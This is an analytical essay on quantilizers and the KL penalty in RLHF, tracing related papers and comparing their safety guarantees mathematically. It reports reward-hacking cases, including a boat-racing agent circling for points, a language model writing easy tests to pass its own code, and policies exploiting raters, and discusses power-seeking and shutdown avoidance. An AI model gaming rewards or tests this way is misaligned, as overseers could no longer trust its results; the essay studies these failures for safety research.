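MIRI's announcement offered a partial answer to the concern that an agent might build a maximizer to do its work. Building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice, but it is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, and a quantilizer will rarely do it if it would be a bizarre action under the base distribution. The 1/q bound limits how often this happens. If people in the base distribution hand their work to a dangerous maximizer once in a million actions, a 0.01-quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000. But programmers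 write and run optimization software every day, so if the base distribution were drawn from their work, some kind of delegation would be ordinary, and the bound would depend on how often the software they start turns out to be dangerous.

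## Work that uses quantilizers by name

Taylor's guarantee takes the base distribution and the proxy reward as given. Researchers who later used quantilizers had to choose both for their own problem, and several changed the definition of a quantilizer to suit it.

### Agents with a faulty reward signal

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that receive false rewards in some situations. One of its examples is a house robot that stands in the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and gets the maximum reward from then on. Another is a real agent that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark had trained on a boat-racing game. It earned a high score by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race.

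In their model, the agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent sees only an observed reward, which can differ from the true one in "corrupt" states. They measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent with full knowledge of the environment would have.

If any state can be corrupt in any way, no agent can do well. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues pair each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both. Its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. For example, a robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead can't know whether the cake reward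 is the false one.

Everitt and colleagues therefore added the assumptions that at most m states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that good states are common. Specifically, for any δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, so at least half have a true reward of 0.5 or more. Ordinary reinforcement learning can still fail almost completely, since a single corrupt state with the highest observed reward can draw the agent to it. An agent that knows about corruption and tries to maximize its expected true reward can fail just as badly, because it settles on one observed reward that may come from a corrupt state.

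Their quantilizing agent first visits every state. It then lists the states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. If the list has N states, the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/N, and any other choice pays at least δ per step. With S states in total, the assumption about good states makes N at least (1 − δ)S, so the average true reward is at least

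δ · (1 − m / ((1 − δ)S))

This is largest when δ = 1 − √(m/S), which limits the average regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(m/S))²

The limit is about 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are.

This agent is a quantilizer whose base distribution is uniform over states and whose q is N/S. Everitt and colleagues proved their result by counting states, but Taylor's bound gives the same key step. A random state is corrupt with probability at most m/S, and multiplying that by 1/q gives m/N. They cited Taylor for the design and thanked her for comments on it. Without quantilizers, the paper would not have this agent, its regret bound or half of its experiment, so this is a *technical use*. But the base distribution is not human behavior, so safety depends on corrupt states being rare among all states, whether or not any human would visit them.

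Random choice helps because corrupt states tend to be the ones the agent prefers. It would achieve nothing if those states were scattered at random. Everitt and colleagues compared this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is slow on a few orderings, which programmers can guard against by shuffling the list first.

The outcome also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and ninety-nine lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that usually takes the best-looking action and occasionally tries a random one will spend nearly all its time in the corrupt state, while an agent that picks at random between the two states will end up in the good one half the time.

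In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Everitt and colleagues therefore also defined a general version, which chooses among policies that earn their rewards in separate sets of states. They meant it only for theoretical use, because the agent would have to estimate the value of every fixed policy. Its bound can also be very weak, since an agent that spends most of its time travelling between good states gets little reward from any one of them.

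They tested the idea on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles had a true reward of 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method, and the softmax version chooses actions more randomly.

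| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The Q-learning agent's observed reward was about 0.92 in all three settings because the agent spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizers usually got much higher true reward, but their results varied widely from run to run.

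The results with one goal tile are odd. Only the goal tile and the corrupt tile have an observed reward of 0.2 or more, so all three values of δ produce the same list of two tiles. Choosing between them at random should average about 0.45 in all three cases. The same calculation gives 0.6 for two goal tiles and 0.72 for four, roughly in line with the table. Everitt and colleagues did not explain the shortfall, but their program may have differed from the simple definition. The regret bound doesn't apply to this grid, because it assumes that good states are common and most tiles here are worth only 0.1.

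### Three games with human demonstrations

Carey used recordings of people as the base distribution, which is closer to Taylor's original suggestion. He changed the rewards in three standard simulations so that the proxy reward differed from the true reward.

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Demonstrations | What the reinforcement learner did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car-RR | How far right the car is | Minus 1 for every time step | 901 | Stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
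| Hopper-RR | How far the robot leans forward | Time spent hopping plus distance covered | 3,835 | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball-RR | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Trapped the ball |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games. He and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours, and the pinball games came from an existing public dataset. To build a quantilizer, he ranked the recorded games by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves in those games, so setting q = 1 gives ordinary imitation learning.

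Ranking whole games avoids the problem of quantilizing each move separately. But the network still has to learn individual moves, and it learns them from a sample of games. Carey acknowledged that both approximations could undermine the theoretical guarantee.

In all three tasks, the quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement learner, but they did not consistently beat imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation, while those with larger values of q did about as well as imitation. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's claim in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is too strong, because imitation was one of the baselines. The experiments show that quantilizing can avoid the reinforcement learner's failures, but imitation is simpler and avoided them too.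 Using the proxy reward brought a clear extra benefit only in Hopper.

Contrary to what the theory suggested, the best result came from Hopper, where there was no guarantee. The guarantee covers only Video Pinball, because there the hidden part of the reward can only be a penalty. Carey's explanation was that the people who leaned forward more also tended to hop better, so the top-ranked runs were better ones to copy.

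The amount of data may also have mattered. The top 1% of the demonstrations is about 38 runs in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. A network that learns from four games could easily do worse than one that learns from 380, even if the four are better games.

The values of q that Carey tested are also unclear. His description of the method gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption to the results lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each. The caption is probably right, since his discussion also mentions q = 0.01, the only value that clearly beat imitation.

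Carey's work is also a *technical use*, because he extended Taylor's theorems and tested her algorithm in experiments. In *When to use quantilization*, he called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety so far, but said that it "has received little attention from the AI safety field". He thought this was partly because researchers were unsure which formal problem it solved that other algorithms did not.

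Carey also credited Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch with independently rediscovering quantilization in *Prediction and Control with Temporal Segment Models* (2017), a paper about robots and other agents that plan with a learned model of the world. The proxy reward is the performance that the model predicts for a plan. This prediction can be badly wrong for plans unlike those in the training data, so a planner that searches for the highest prediction may choose a plan only because its predicted performance is too high. Sampling from the better plans within a familiar distribution reduces this risk.

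According to Carey, Mishra and his co-authors developed their method independently, and he applied the term "quantilization" to it afterward. The term may well be accurate. Carey also remarked that they did not analyze in much detail why the method worked, which Taylor's theory would have partly explained.

### Quantilizers and power-seeking

Turner and Tadepalli (2022) studied quantilizers in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* to find out whether agents that optimize less hard still tend to stay active and keep their options open, whatever their goal. Earlier work by Turner and others had shown this tendency in agents that choose optimally.

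Turner and Tadepalli's simplest example comes from Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, and a maximizer survives in four of them, because two of the three outcomes require him to be alive. They proved a general version: if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, then at least n times as many rearrangements of the agent's values favor the larger set as favor the smaller one. They showed that this holds for quantilizers with a uniform base distribution, as well as for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers and agents that draw several options at random and take the best.

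In the Pac-Man example, a quantilizer with q = 1/3 always picks the best outcome, as the maximizer does. With q = 2/3, it picks one of the best two outcomes with equal probability. Death and survival are then equally likely if death is among the best two, and Pac-Man always survives if death is the worst outcome. Two of the six arrangements of his values therefore favor survival, and none favors death. With q = 1, he survives two times out of three regardless of his values. No choice of q makes the quantilizer favor death more often than survival.

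This result depends on the uniform base distribution, which already gives more weight to whichever side has more outcomes. If the base distribution instead gave death a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01, a 0.5-quantilizer could at most double the probability of surviving, from 0.02 to 0.04, whatever its values. In the case that worries Turner and Tadepalli, Pac-Man's death corresponds to an AI allowing its designers to switch it off. If the base policy almost always allows this, a quantilizer with a moderate q will usually allow it too. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to use a uniform base distribution, but a weak argument against quantilizing a trusted one.

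This is a small *technical use*. Turner and Tadepalli applied Taylor's definition to one of the seven decision rules in a single proposition. They also proved a broader theorem about any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, including quantilizing over a uniform distribution. Taylor's paper gave them an example, but their theory didn't depend on it. Turner included the general theory as a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

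### Soft optimization

Much of the discussion about improving quantilizers has taken place on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work. Writers there often use "soft optimization" or "mild optimization" for any method designed to stop short of fully optimizing a proxy.

Some of these posts extend Taylor's definition. In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy posted *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, which adapts quantilization to Markov decision processes, the standard model of an agent that moves from state to state. Abram Demski posted *Recursive Quantilization* the same year.

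Gillen (2023), in *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, proposed a way to choose q. The agent should know how reliable its proxy is and limit its optimization accordingly. Gillen's simplest formalization uses a generalization bound, which limits a learned function's average error on new examples from its training distribution. Such a bound doesn't cover the unusual actions a maximizer might find. But the cap on likelihood ratios means a quantilizer can increase the average error by a factor of at most 1/q. If the bound puts the average error at 0.01 and the designers can tolerate 0.1, they can set q to 0.1.

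The most awkward guess in the quantilizer's guarantee is the size of the hidden loss under the base distribution. The proposal would replace that guess with a number that designers could derive from data. It also makes technical use of Taylor's idea, since the calculation depends on the 1/q cap.

The method's weak point is its bound on average error. One reader of *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* objected that classical learning theory is flawed because it predicts that neural networks should overfit in cases where they don't. A bound that is too pessimistic would make the method useless. If the true average error were 0.01 but the best available bound were 0.5, no value of q could guarantee an error of at most 0.1, and even plain imitation would look too risky.

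Another reader thought the proposal would only limit the damage from optimizing a proxy, not solve the problem as Gillen's summary had claimed. That seems right insofar as any q below 1 allows some extra error. A commenter also discussed whether a quantilizer would choose to remain one, and said that Alex Appel had work, not yet public at the time, showing that quantilizing agents can be stable in this sense.

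In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a program for people entering the field, set out to investigate variations of Taylor's original quantilizer algorithm, according to its *AISC team report*.

Other connections on the forum are much looser. LessWrong's *Mild Optimization* page lists Gillen's and Carey's posts alongside Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which was written in 2011, years before anyone had written about quantilizers. Users have also filed a later series, *Aspiration-based designs*, under the topic of quantilization. Forum topics group posts by subject, and someone other than the writer can add a post to one. Being listed under a topic is therefore even weaker evidence of influence than a citation, and is at most *relabeling*.

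### One alternative among seven

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses a problem that quantilizers are also meant to address. An agent that takes several steps can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but very easy. The *MONA* method rewards each step according to how useful an overseer expects it to be, and does not let rewards from later steps influence the training of earlier ones. This removed the incentive to write easy tests, and the resulting code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

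Farquhar and colleagues' method does not use quantilization. They cited Taylor once in their survey of related work, as an example of attempts to avoid overoptimization. An appendix compares seven existing ways to prevent reward hacking, including quantilization. They wrote that quantilization replaces maximizing with doing "fairly well" relative to some distribution of returns, and that the right quantile and distribution are both hard to set. This is a fair practical objection, but their description makes quantilization sound like satisficing because it leaves out the 1/q cap, which distinguishes a quantilizer from a satisficer.

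This is a *passing citation*. The experiments compared the new method with ordinary reinforcement learning and did not include a quantilizer, even though two of the three test settings used a language model. Everitt and colleagues had used a small grid, Carey had used simulated games, and Turner and Tadepalli had mainly proved theorems. None of the four papers applied a quantilizer to a language model.

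The appendix also has an entry for regularization, meaning methods that keep a policy close to where it started. Its main example is the KL penalty, which is standard for language models. Farquhar and colleagues observed that the starting policy often comes from something like imitation learning, which makes its role similar to that of a quantilizer's base distribution. Even so, they listed the two methods separately, rather than treating one as a version of the other, and criticized them for different reasons. They objected to the KL penalty because the distance it measures has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is.

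## Where the KL penalty in language-model training came from

The KL penalty is older than the quantilizer. It began in control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as robot arms, and reached language models through a program that composed melodies. Researchers who passed it along mostly credited the people they got it from, so its history is fairly easy to follow.

### KL control

In KL control, an agent tries to maximize its reward minus a penalty for departing from a prior policy that its designers choose in advance. The penalty is the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the prior. Emanuel Todorov published an influential version in 2007. He mainly wanted to make control problems easier to solve, and this penalty makes the normally nonlinear equations for the best policy linear. In 2012, Hilbert Kappen and two co-authors, and separately Konrad Rawlik and two others,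 treated such problems as statistical inference.

The priors in this early work were often simple, and the two described here didn't represent behavior that anyone had reason to trust. Rawlik's algorithm used the agent's own policy from the previous round of training as its prior, so the penalty kept each update small but didn't tie the agent to a fixed starting point. G-learning, a 2015 algorithm by Roy Fox and colleagues, penalized the agent for departing from a uniform distribution over actions, which made the agent less likely to overestimate an action's value from noisy early data.

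### Melodies, molecules and chatbots

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, used a prior that had learned from human work. They trained a neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note of a melody. Its tunes wandered, and 63% of its notes belonged to some excessively repeated stretch. They then used reinforcement learning to make the network follow rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs, with a frozen copy of the original network as the prior. The training maximized

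E[r(x)] / c − D(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a whole melody, r(x) is its score under the rules, and E is the average over melodies that the trained policy π produces. A larger c gives the prior more weight. Multiplying everything by c gives the form that language-model developers use, E[r(x)] − β·D(π ‖ π₀), with β in place of c. The log likelihood ratio of a melody is the sum of the log ratios of its notes, so a program can charge for each note as it goes and the total will be right for the whole melody.

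One of the best versions cut excessive repetition from 63% to 0.02% and raised the share of notes in motifs from 6% to 74%. Online raters also preferred its melodies to the original network's. When Jaques and her co-authors trained a network on the rules alone, it lost almost everything it had learned from the songs. The notes it played had a typical probability of about 0.026 under the original network, roughly what random choice among the 38 possible actions would give.

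They used the penalty partly because they distrusted the reward. They wrote that hand-crafted rewards often "cannot be fully trusted" and that data alone can be biased, so they wanted a method that did not rely completely on either. Taylor had a similar reason for quantilizing, but their reference list does not include her. They credited Todorov, Kappen and Rawlik for KL control.

The paper also contains an early example of the penalty's limits. In a second experiment, the network wrote out molecules as strings of characters, and the reward favored valid, drug-like ones. The researchers found that the network could exploit this reward by repeating a one-atom molecule or writing long chains of carbon, so they added special penalties for both. Even then, the trained network tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, and its average on one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.678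 to 0.417. The researchers attributed this partly to carbon already being very likely under the original network. The KL penalty does little to discourage an exploit that is already common under the prior. A quantilizer has the same weakness when harmful actions are common in its base distribution.

*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied the method, previously used for music, to conversation. The team recorded 14,232 exchanges between people and chatbots and trained new chatbots on this fixed dataset. The reward was based on signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive sentiment, long replies and the number of times they typed "ha", plus a small bonus for asking questions.

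Caution about estimated values is especially important when a system learns from a fixed record, because the record has few examples of unusual replies. Estimates of those replies' value are noisy, so a system that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an overestimate. Chatbots trained without the KL penalty asked a question every turn and filled every reply to the 30-token limit (a token is a word or part of a word) with phrases like "where did you say to me?" Raters scored the chatbots on five seven-point scales, and the totals were 14.0 to 14.7 with the penalty and 10.6 to 11.9 without it.

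The lowest-scoring method drew several candidate words from the pretrained model and kept the one with the highest estimated value, which is best-of-n sampling applied to single words. Its estimates came from a network that had drifted away from realistic language, so they were unreliable even for ordinary words. Compared with the pretrained model, the chatbots trained with the KL penalty drew more positive reactions from people but did not get better quality ratings. Jaques and colleagues thought the rewards they used did not fully capture what makes a good conversation.

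### The penalty in RLHF

A team at OpenAI brought the penalty into what became the standard recipe for RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and had people choose the best of four outputs. They then trained the policy on a modified version of the reward model's score r. In the notation used here, with x for the prompt and y for the reply, it is

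R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

On average, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence, so this is the same objective that Jaques and her co-authors had used.

For the summarization tasks, the team kept β fixed, at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. But two runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base policy, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, they therefore chose a target distance and let a simple controller adjust β:

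e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

For example, if the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 15, the error is 0.5. The controller limits it to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. If the divergence is 9, the error is −0.1 and β falls by 1%.

The KL targets were 6 for making text vividly descriptive and 10 for making it positive and happy. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 10 means that the trained policy makes its own 24-token continuations about e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as the base policy does (as a geometric mean). The team did not derive either target from a limit on possible harm, whereas a designer might try to derive a quantilizer's q that way.

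Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, rewarding the policy for keeping its outputs varied. It keeps the policy near "the range where r is valid", since the reward model, r, had learned from outputs of the base policy. In the style tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, which the raters were not asked to judge.

They tested training without the penalty by rewarding positive sentiment, as scored by a classifier trained on Amazon reviews. In the samples they published, the policy gave the same answer to every prompt, which included the string "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". They then replaced the penalty with a separate entropy bonus, which made the outputs more varied, but they were still gibberish. Both policies scored about 8.0 on average, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance, according to the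 classifier, that the text was positive. Variety alone was therefore not enough, and the policy needed something to keep it close to real language. The experiment can't separate the other two reasons, because the classifier was wrong about gibberish and also couldn't reward coherence.

The penalty did not stop the policy from exploiting the raters. In the summarization tasks, the policy trained with the most human feedback learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copied sentences made up 71% of its output sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. One explanation the team offered was that copying is easy to check, so raters who looked mainly for copying could work quickly. Copied sentences are ordinary English, and the base policy sometimes copied too, so a penalty on unlikely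 text could do little to prevent it.

A programming mistake illustrated the same point. The bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty, and the resulting model wrote fluent text with the worst possible ratings. The team had told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon produced only that, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep and didn't notice until training had finished. The base policy had learned from the web, where explicit text is fairly common, so staying close to it kept the output readable but did not stop it from being explicit.

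The team also used a remedy with no counterpart in Taylor's proposal. If the policy drifts away from the text the reward model was trained on, people can rate samples from the new policy and the developers can retrain the reward model on those ratings. This seemed to help with summarization but made little difference in the style tasks.

### Did quantilizers play any part?

Keeping the policy where the reward model is valid is very close to Taylor's motive, because both treat the score as trustworthy only near familiar behavior. But Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following the two papers by Jaques and her co-authors, and none of the three papers cites Taylor. The Jaques papers account for the motive as well as the formula, since *Sequence Tutor* had already proposed the penalty partly because rewards can't be fully trusted.

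Some of the OpenAI team had probably heard of quantilizers, however. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2019 paper, had earlier co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of practical research problems such as reward hacking. *Concrete Problems* thanks Jessica Taylor, among others, for discussions and comments. It also cites five works in a sentence about MIRI's research on very advanced AI, and one of them is very probably the quantilizer paper, judging by its place in the alphabetical reference list. Christiano had a closer connection to MIRI's work, having co-written *Reflective Oracles*.

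That would be a passing citation, and the survey made no visible use of the idea. Amodei and colleagues listed ten possible approaches to reward hacking, including capping the reward and combining several rewards, but neither quantilizing nor a KL penalty is among them. They came closest when discussing side effects, where they suggested starting from a policy known to be safe but not very good and improving it from there. They compared this to reachability analysis and robust policy improvement, two areas of research on control and reinforcement learning. These researchers could therefore have met the idea of improving on a trusted policy in several places.

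*Concrete Problems* could also have influenced *Sequence Tutor* through conversation, since both papers had authors at Google Brain and *Sequence Tutor* appeared five months later. But *Sequence Tutor* does not cite the survey, and its acknowledgements mention only discussions about reinforcement learning, control and related technical matters.

The KL penalty therefore originated independently of quantilizers. Todorov's work came nearly a decade before Taylor's, and each later step has a documented source. Knowing about quantilizers may have made Amodei or Christiano more receptive to the penalty, though the paper would not show this. But *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* could have had the same objective, controller and references even if Taylor had never written about quantilizers.

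### A Bayesian reading

Three years later, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) wrote in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the motivation for the penalty was still "not widely understood". They offered a reason for it that holds even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A policy that maximizes reward alone will put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or share it among texts that tie for the top score. They called this distribution collapse, and it is a problem because people usually want a language model to produce many different good texts.

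With the penalty, the best possible policy is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp( r(x)/β ) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in light of evidence. The base policy is the prior belief, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favor of x, and π* is the revised belief. To see why π* is best, write out the divergence of any policy π from it:

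D(π ‖ π*) = D(π ‖ π₀) − E[r(x)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by −β turns the first two terms on the right into the training objective. The last term does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing the distance to π*, which is zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose the base policy produces a short reply with probability 0.9 and a long one with probability 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 1, respectively. With β = 1, the long reply's weight becomes 0.1 × e, or 0.27, and its final probability is 0.23. With β = 0.5, the probability is 0.45, and with β = 0.1 it is above 0.999. As β falls toward 0, the policy approaches a pure maximizer.

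Ziegler and colleagues had already printed the formula in 2019 and used it to estimate how far their trained policies fell short of the best possible ones. The Bayesian reading also had precedents in the inference approach to control from 2012 and in a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, which Korbak and colleagues credited. Their contribution was to argue that the Bayesian reading was the right way to think about training language models. They wrote that calling the method reinforcement learning is "just a redescription of it that happens to be correct".

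The account by Korbak and his co-authors also came after the method was in use. But it fits the history better than an account in terms of quantilizers, because researchers had developed KL control partly as a form of inference before Jaques and her co-authors adopted it. The penalty also has a different purpose in each account. Taylor started from a proxy that might be wrong, whereas Korbak and his co-authors listed faulty reward models among the problems they had set aside. They did not cite Taylor.

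They acknowledged limits to the Bayesian interpretation. Other researchers had found that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and the interpretation did not yet explain why. It also gave little guidance on practical choices such as the size of β.

This reading has the advantage of separating the choice of an ideal policy from the method of reaching it. A developer could adjust the model's weights, or leave them alone and select among its outputs. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which concerns simulating reinforcement learning on black-box agents, proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole run of steps instead of a single text. It credits Korbak and his co-authors for discussing the result and notes that it was already known in the control literature.

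### The penalty in 2025 and 2026

Another way to limit how far a model moves is to stop training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen level. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), using an explicit penalty instead often makes little difference. In experiments it cites, a penalty produced more proxy reward at the same KL divergence but no more true reward. If that holds generally, overoptimization depends more on how far the model moves than on whether a penalty limits the movement.

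Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the training algorithm that Ziegler and his co-authors used, also discourages large changes at each update. But it measures each change from the policy just before that update, as Rawlik's algorithm did, so many small updates can still move a model far from its base policy.

The KL penalty has become less common in training on tasks where a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on code. GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, has a KL term in its published objective. In March 2025, researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University released DAPO, a recipe for mathematical reasoning that leaves the term out. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning may need to move far from where it started, so there is no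 need to restrict it.

The argument is reasonable when the checker is reliable, since a correct answer to an equation is correct however strange the working looks. Coherence also matters less if people read only the final answer. The argument is weaker for code, where a model may be able to pass the tests without doing the task. In the experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a model that wrote its own tests learned to write easy ones. Without a KL penalty, the training objective does not penalize the model for finding a trick that the base policy would almost never have tried.

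Developers can train the same model on human preferences with a KL penalty and on verifiable tasks without one. The penalty is the usual basis for claiming that such a model is a quantilizer in practice, so anyone who makes that claim has to say which part of the training they mean.

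## How KL penalties and best-of-n sampling compare with quantilizers

Some people on LessWrong claim that AI developers have been quantilizing by accident. They argue that a pretrained language model is a fairly safe distribution, and that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty improves its outputs by a limited amount, as a quantilizer does. They say developers added the penalty because outputs turned to gibberish without it, and that the safety benefit was a side effect.

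The historical part is half right. Ziegler and colleagues used the KL penalty partly to avoid gibberish, but also because they had doubts about the reward model. Doubt about the reward model is now the textbook reason for the penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn that a policy trained without one may exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving.

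Other readers on the forum reply that staying close to a safe policy was not Taylor's main contribution. They point to her theorem that no strategy earns more proxy reward than a quantilizer if designers know only the average hidden cost under the base policy. They add that best-of-n sampling and ideal training with a KL constraint are each optimal by their own, similar criteria. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on what each method guarantees and against what kind of harm.

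### An average limit and a cap

In the Bayesian reading of the KL penalty, the optimal policy has a likelihood ratio of exp(r(x)/β)/Z for reply x, which grows exponentially with the score and has no fixed upper limit. A quantilizer uses only the order of the scores, so the size of the best reply's lead over the others has no effect.

Suppose scores under the base policy follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one reply that has a base probability of one in a million and scores 10 because of a flaw in the reward model. With β = 1, the KL-penalized policy produces this reply about 1.3% of the time. If the flaw gives it a score of 20, the policy produces it 99.7% of the time. A 0.01-quantilizer produces it 0.01% of the time in both cases.

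That comparison holds β fixed, but the two methods also differ when they have the same KL divergence from the base policy. A 0.01-quantilizer makes each reply in its top 1% a hundred times as likely, so its KL divergence is the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the base policy causes a disaster once in a million replies, the quantilizer does so at most once in 10,000, as in the earlier example.

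Now take a policy that causes a disaster with probability a and shares the remaining probability among the harmless replies in their old proportions. If the base rate of disasters is p, its KL divergence is

a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p))

For p = 0.000001 and a = 0.38, the first term is about 4.88 and the second about −0.30, for a total of roughly 4.6. This policy has the same divergence as the quantilizer, but its disaster rate is 38%. Training could produce this policy. If the proxy reward is 1 for disastrous replies and 0 for all others, it is the best policy under a KL penalty with β of about 0.075.

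Limiting KL divergence gives only slightly more protection when disasters are rarer under the base policy. At a base rate of one in a trillion, a 0.01-quantilizer causes a disaster at most once in 10 billion replies, while a policy with the same KL divergence can still reach about 18%. Raising the disaster rate from p to a much higher rate a takes a KL divergence of roughly a·log(1/p), and the logarithm only doubles when p falls from a millionth to a trillionth. To guarantee a disaster rate of at most one in 10,000 from a base rate of one in a million, a developer relying on KL alone would have to keep the divergence below about 0.00036 nats, far below the targets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used.

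These are worst cases, in which the proxy reward is highest for exactly the wrong replies. In a milder case, the base policy's scores follow a standard normal distribution and only very high scores are suspicious. At the same KL divergence from the base policy, 4.6 nats, the KL-penalized policy has an average score of 3.03 and the quantilizer 2.67. But the KL-penalized policy scores above 5 about 2.5% of the time, compared with about 0.003% for the quantilizer and 0.00003% for the base policy. If such scores usually come from errors in the reward model, the higher average is not worth the added risk.

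*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes how developers commonly clip the log likelihood ratio of each sampled reply before adding it to the penalty, so that a few extreme samples don't destabilize training. Unlike a quantilizer's cap, clipping doesn't limit how much more likely the policy can make a reply. If the threshold is 5, a reply that has become e²⁰ times as likely adds no more to the penalty than one that has become e⁵ times as likely. Clipping also changes the objective, and more data does not remove the resulting mismatch.

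### How bad a rare reply can be

The KL penalty does have a guarantee like Taylor's, but it depends on a stronger assumption. By a standard inequality due to Donsker and Varadhan, any hidden cost c satisfies

E_π[c(x)] ≤ β · D(π ‖ π₀) + β · log E₀[exp(c(x)/β)]

where E_π is the average over replies from the trained policy and E₀ is the average over replies from the base policy. The last term does not depend on the trained policy. If designers know an upper limit for it, then maximizing reward minus β times the KL divergence also maximizes the reward they can guarantee after subtracting the hidden cost.

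Taylor's 1/q bound for quantilizers requires designers to know only the average of c. The corresponding bound for a KL penalty requires them to know the average of exp(c/β), which gives far more weight to extreme costs. If this average is at most 2 and only one reply in a million does any harm, that reply can do at most about 13.8β of harm, or about 1.4 points of reward when β = 0.1. Taylor's bound would still hold if the same reply did a million times the average harm.

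An upper limit of 1.4 points may be reasonable if the worst a chatbot can do is write a rude or useless answer. It is much less plausible for a model that can run commands on a company's computers, because a command the base policy almost never issues could delete everything.

Harm is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows, as is the case for financial returns. The average of exp(c/β) is then infinite for every β, and the inequality gives no guarantee.

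### Heavy-tailed errors

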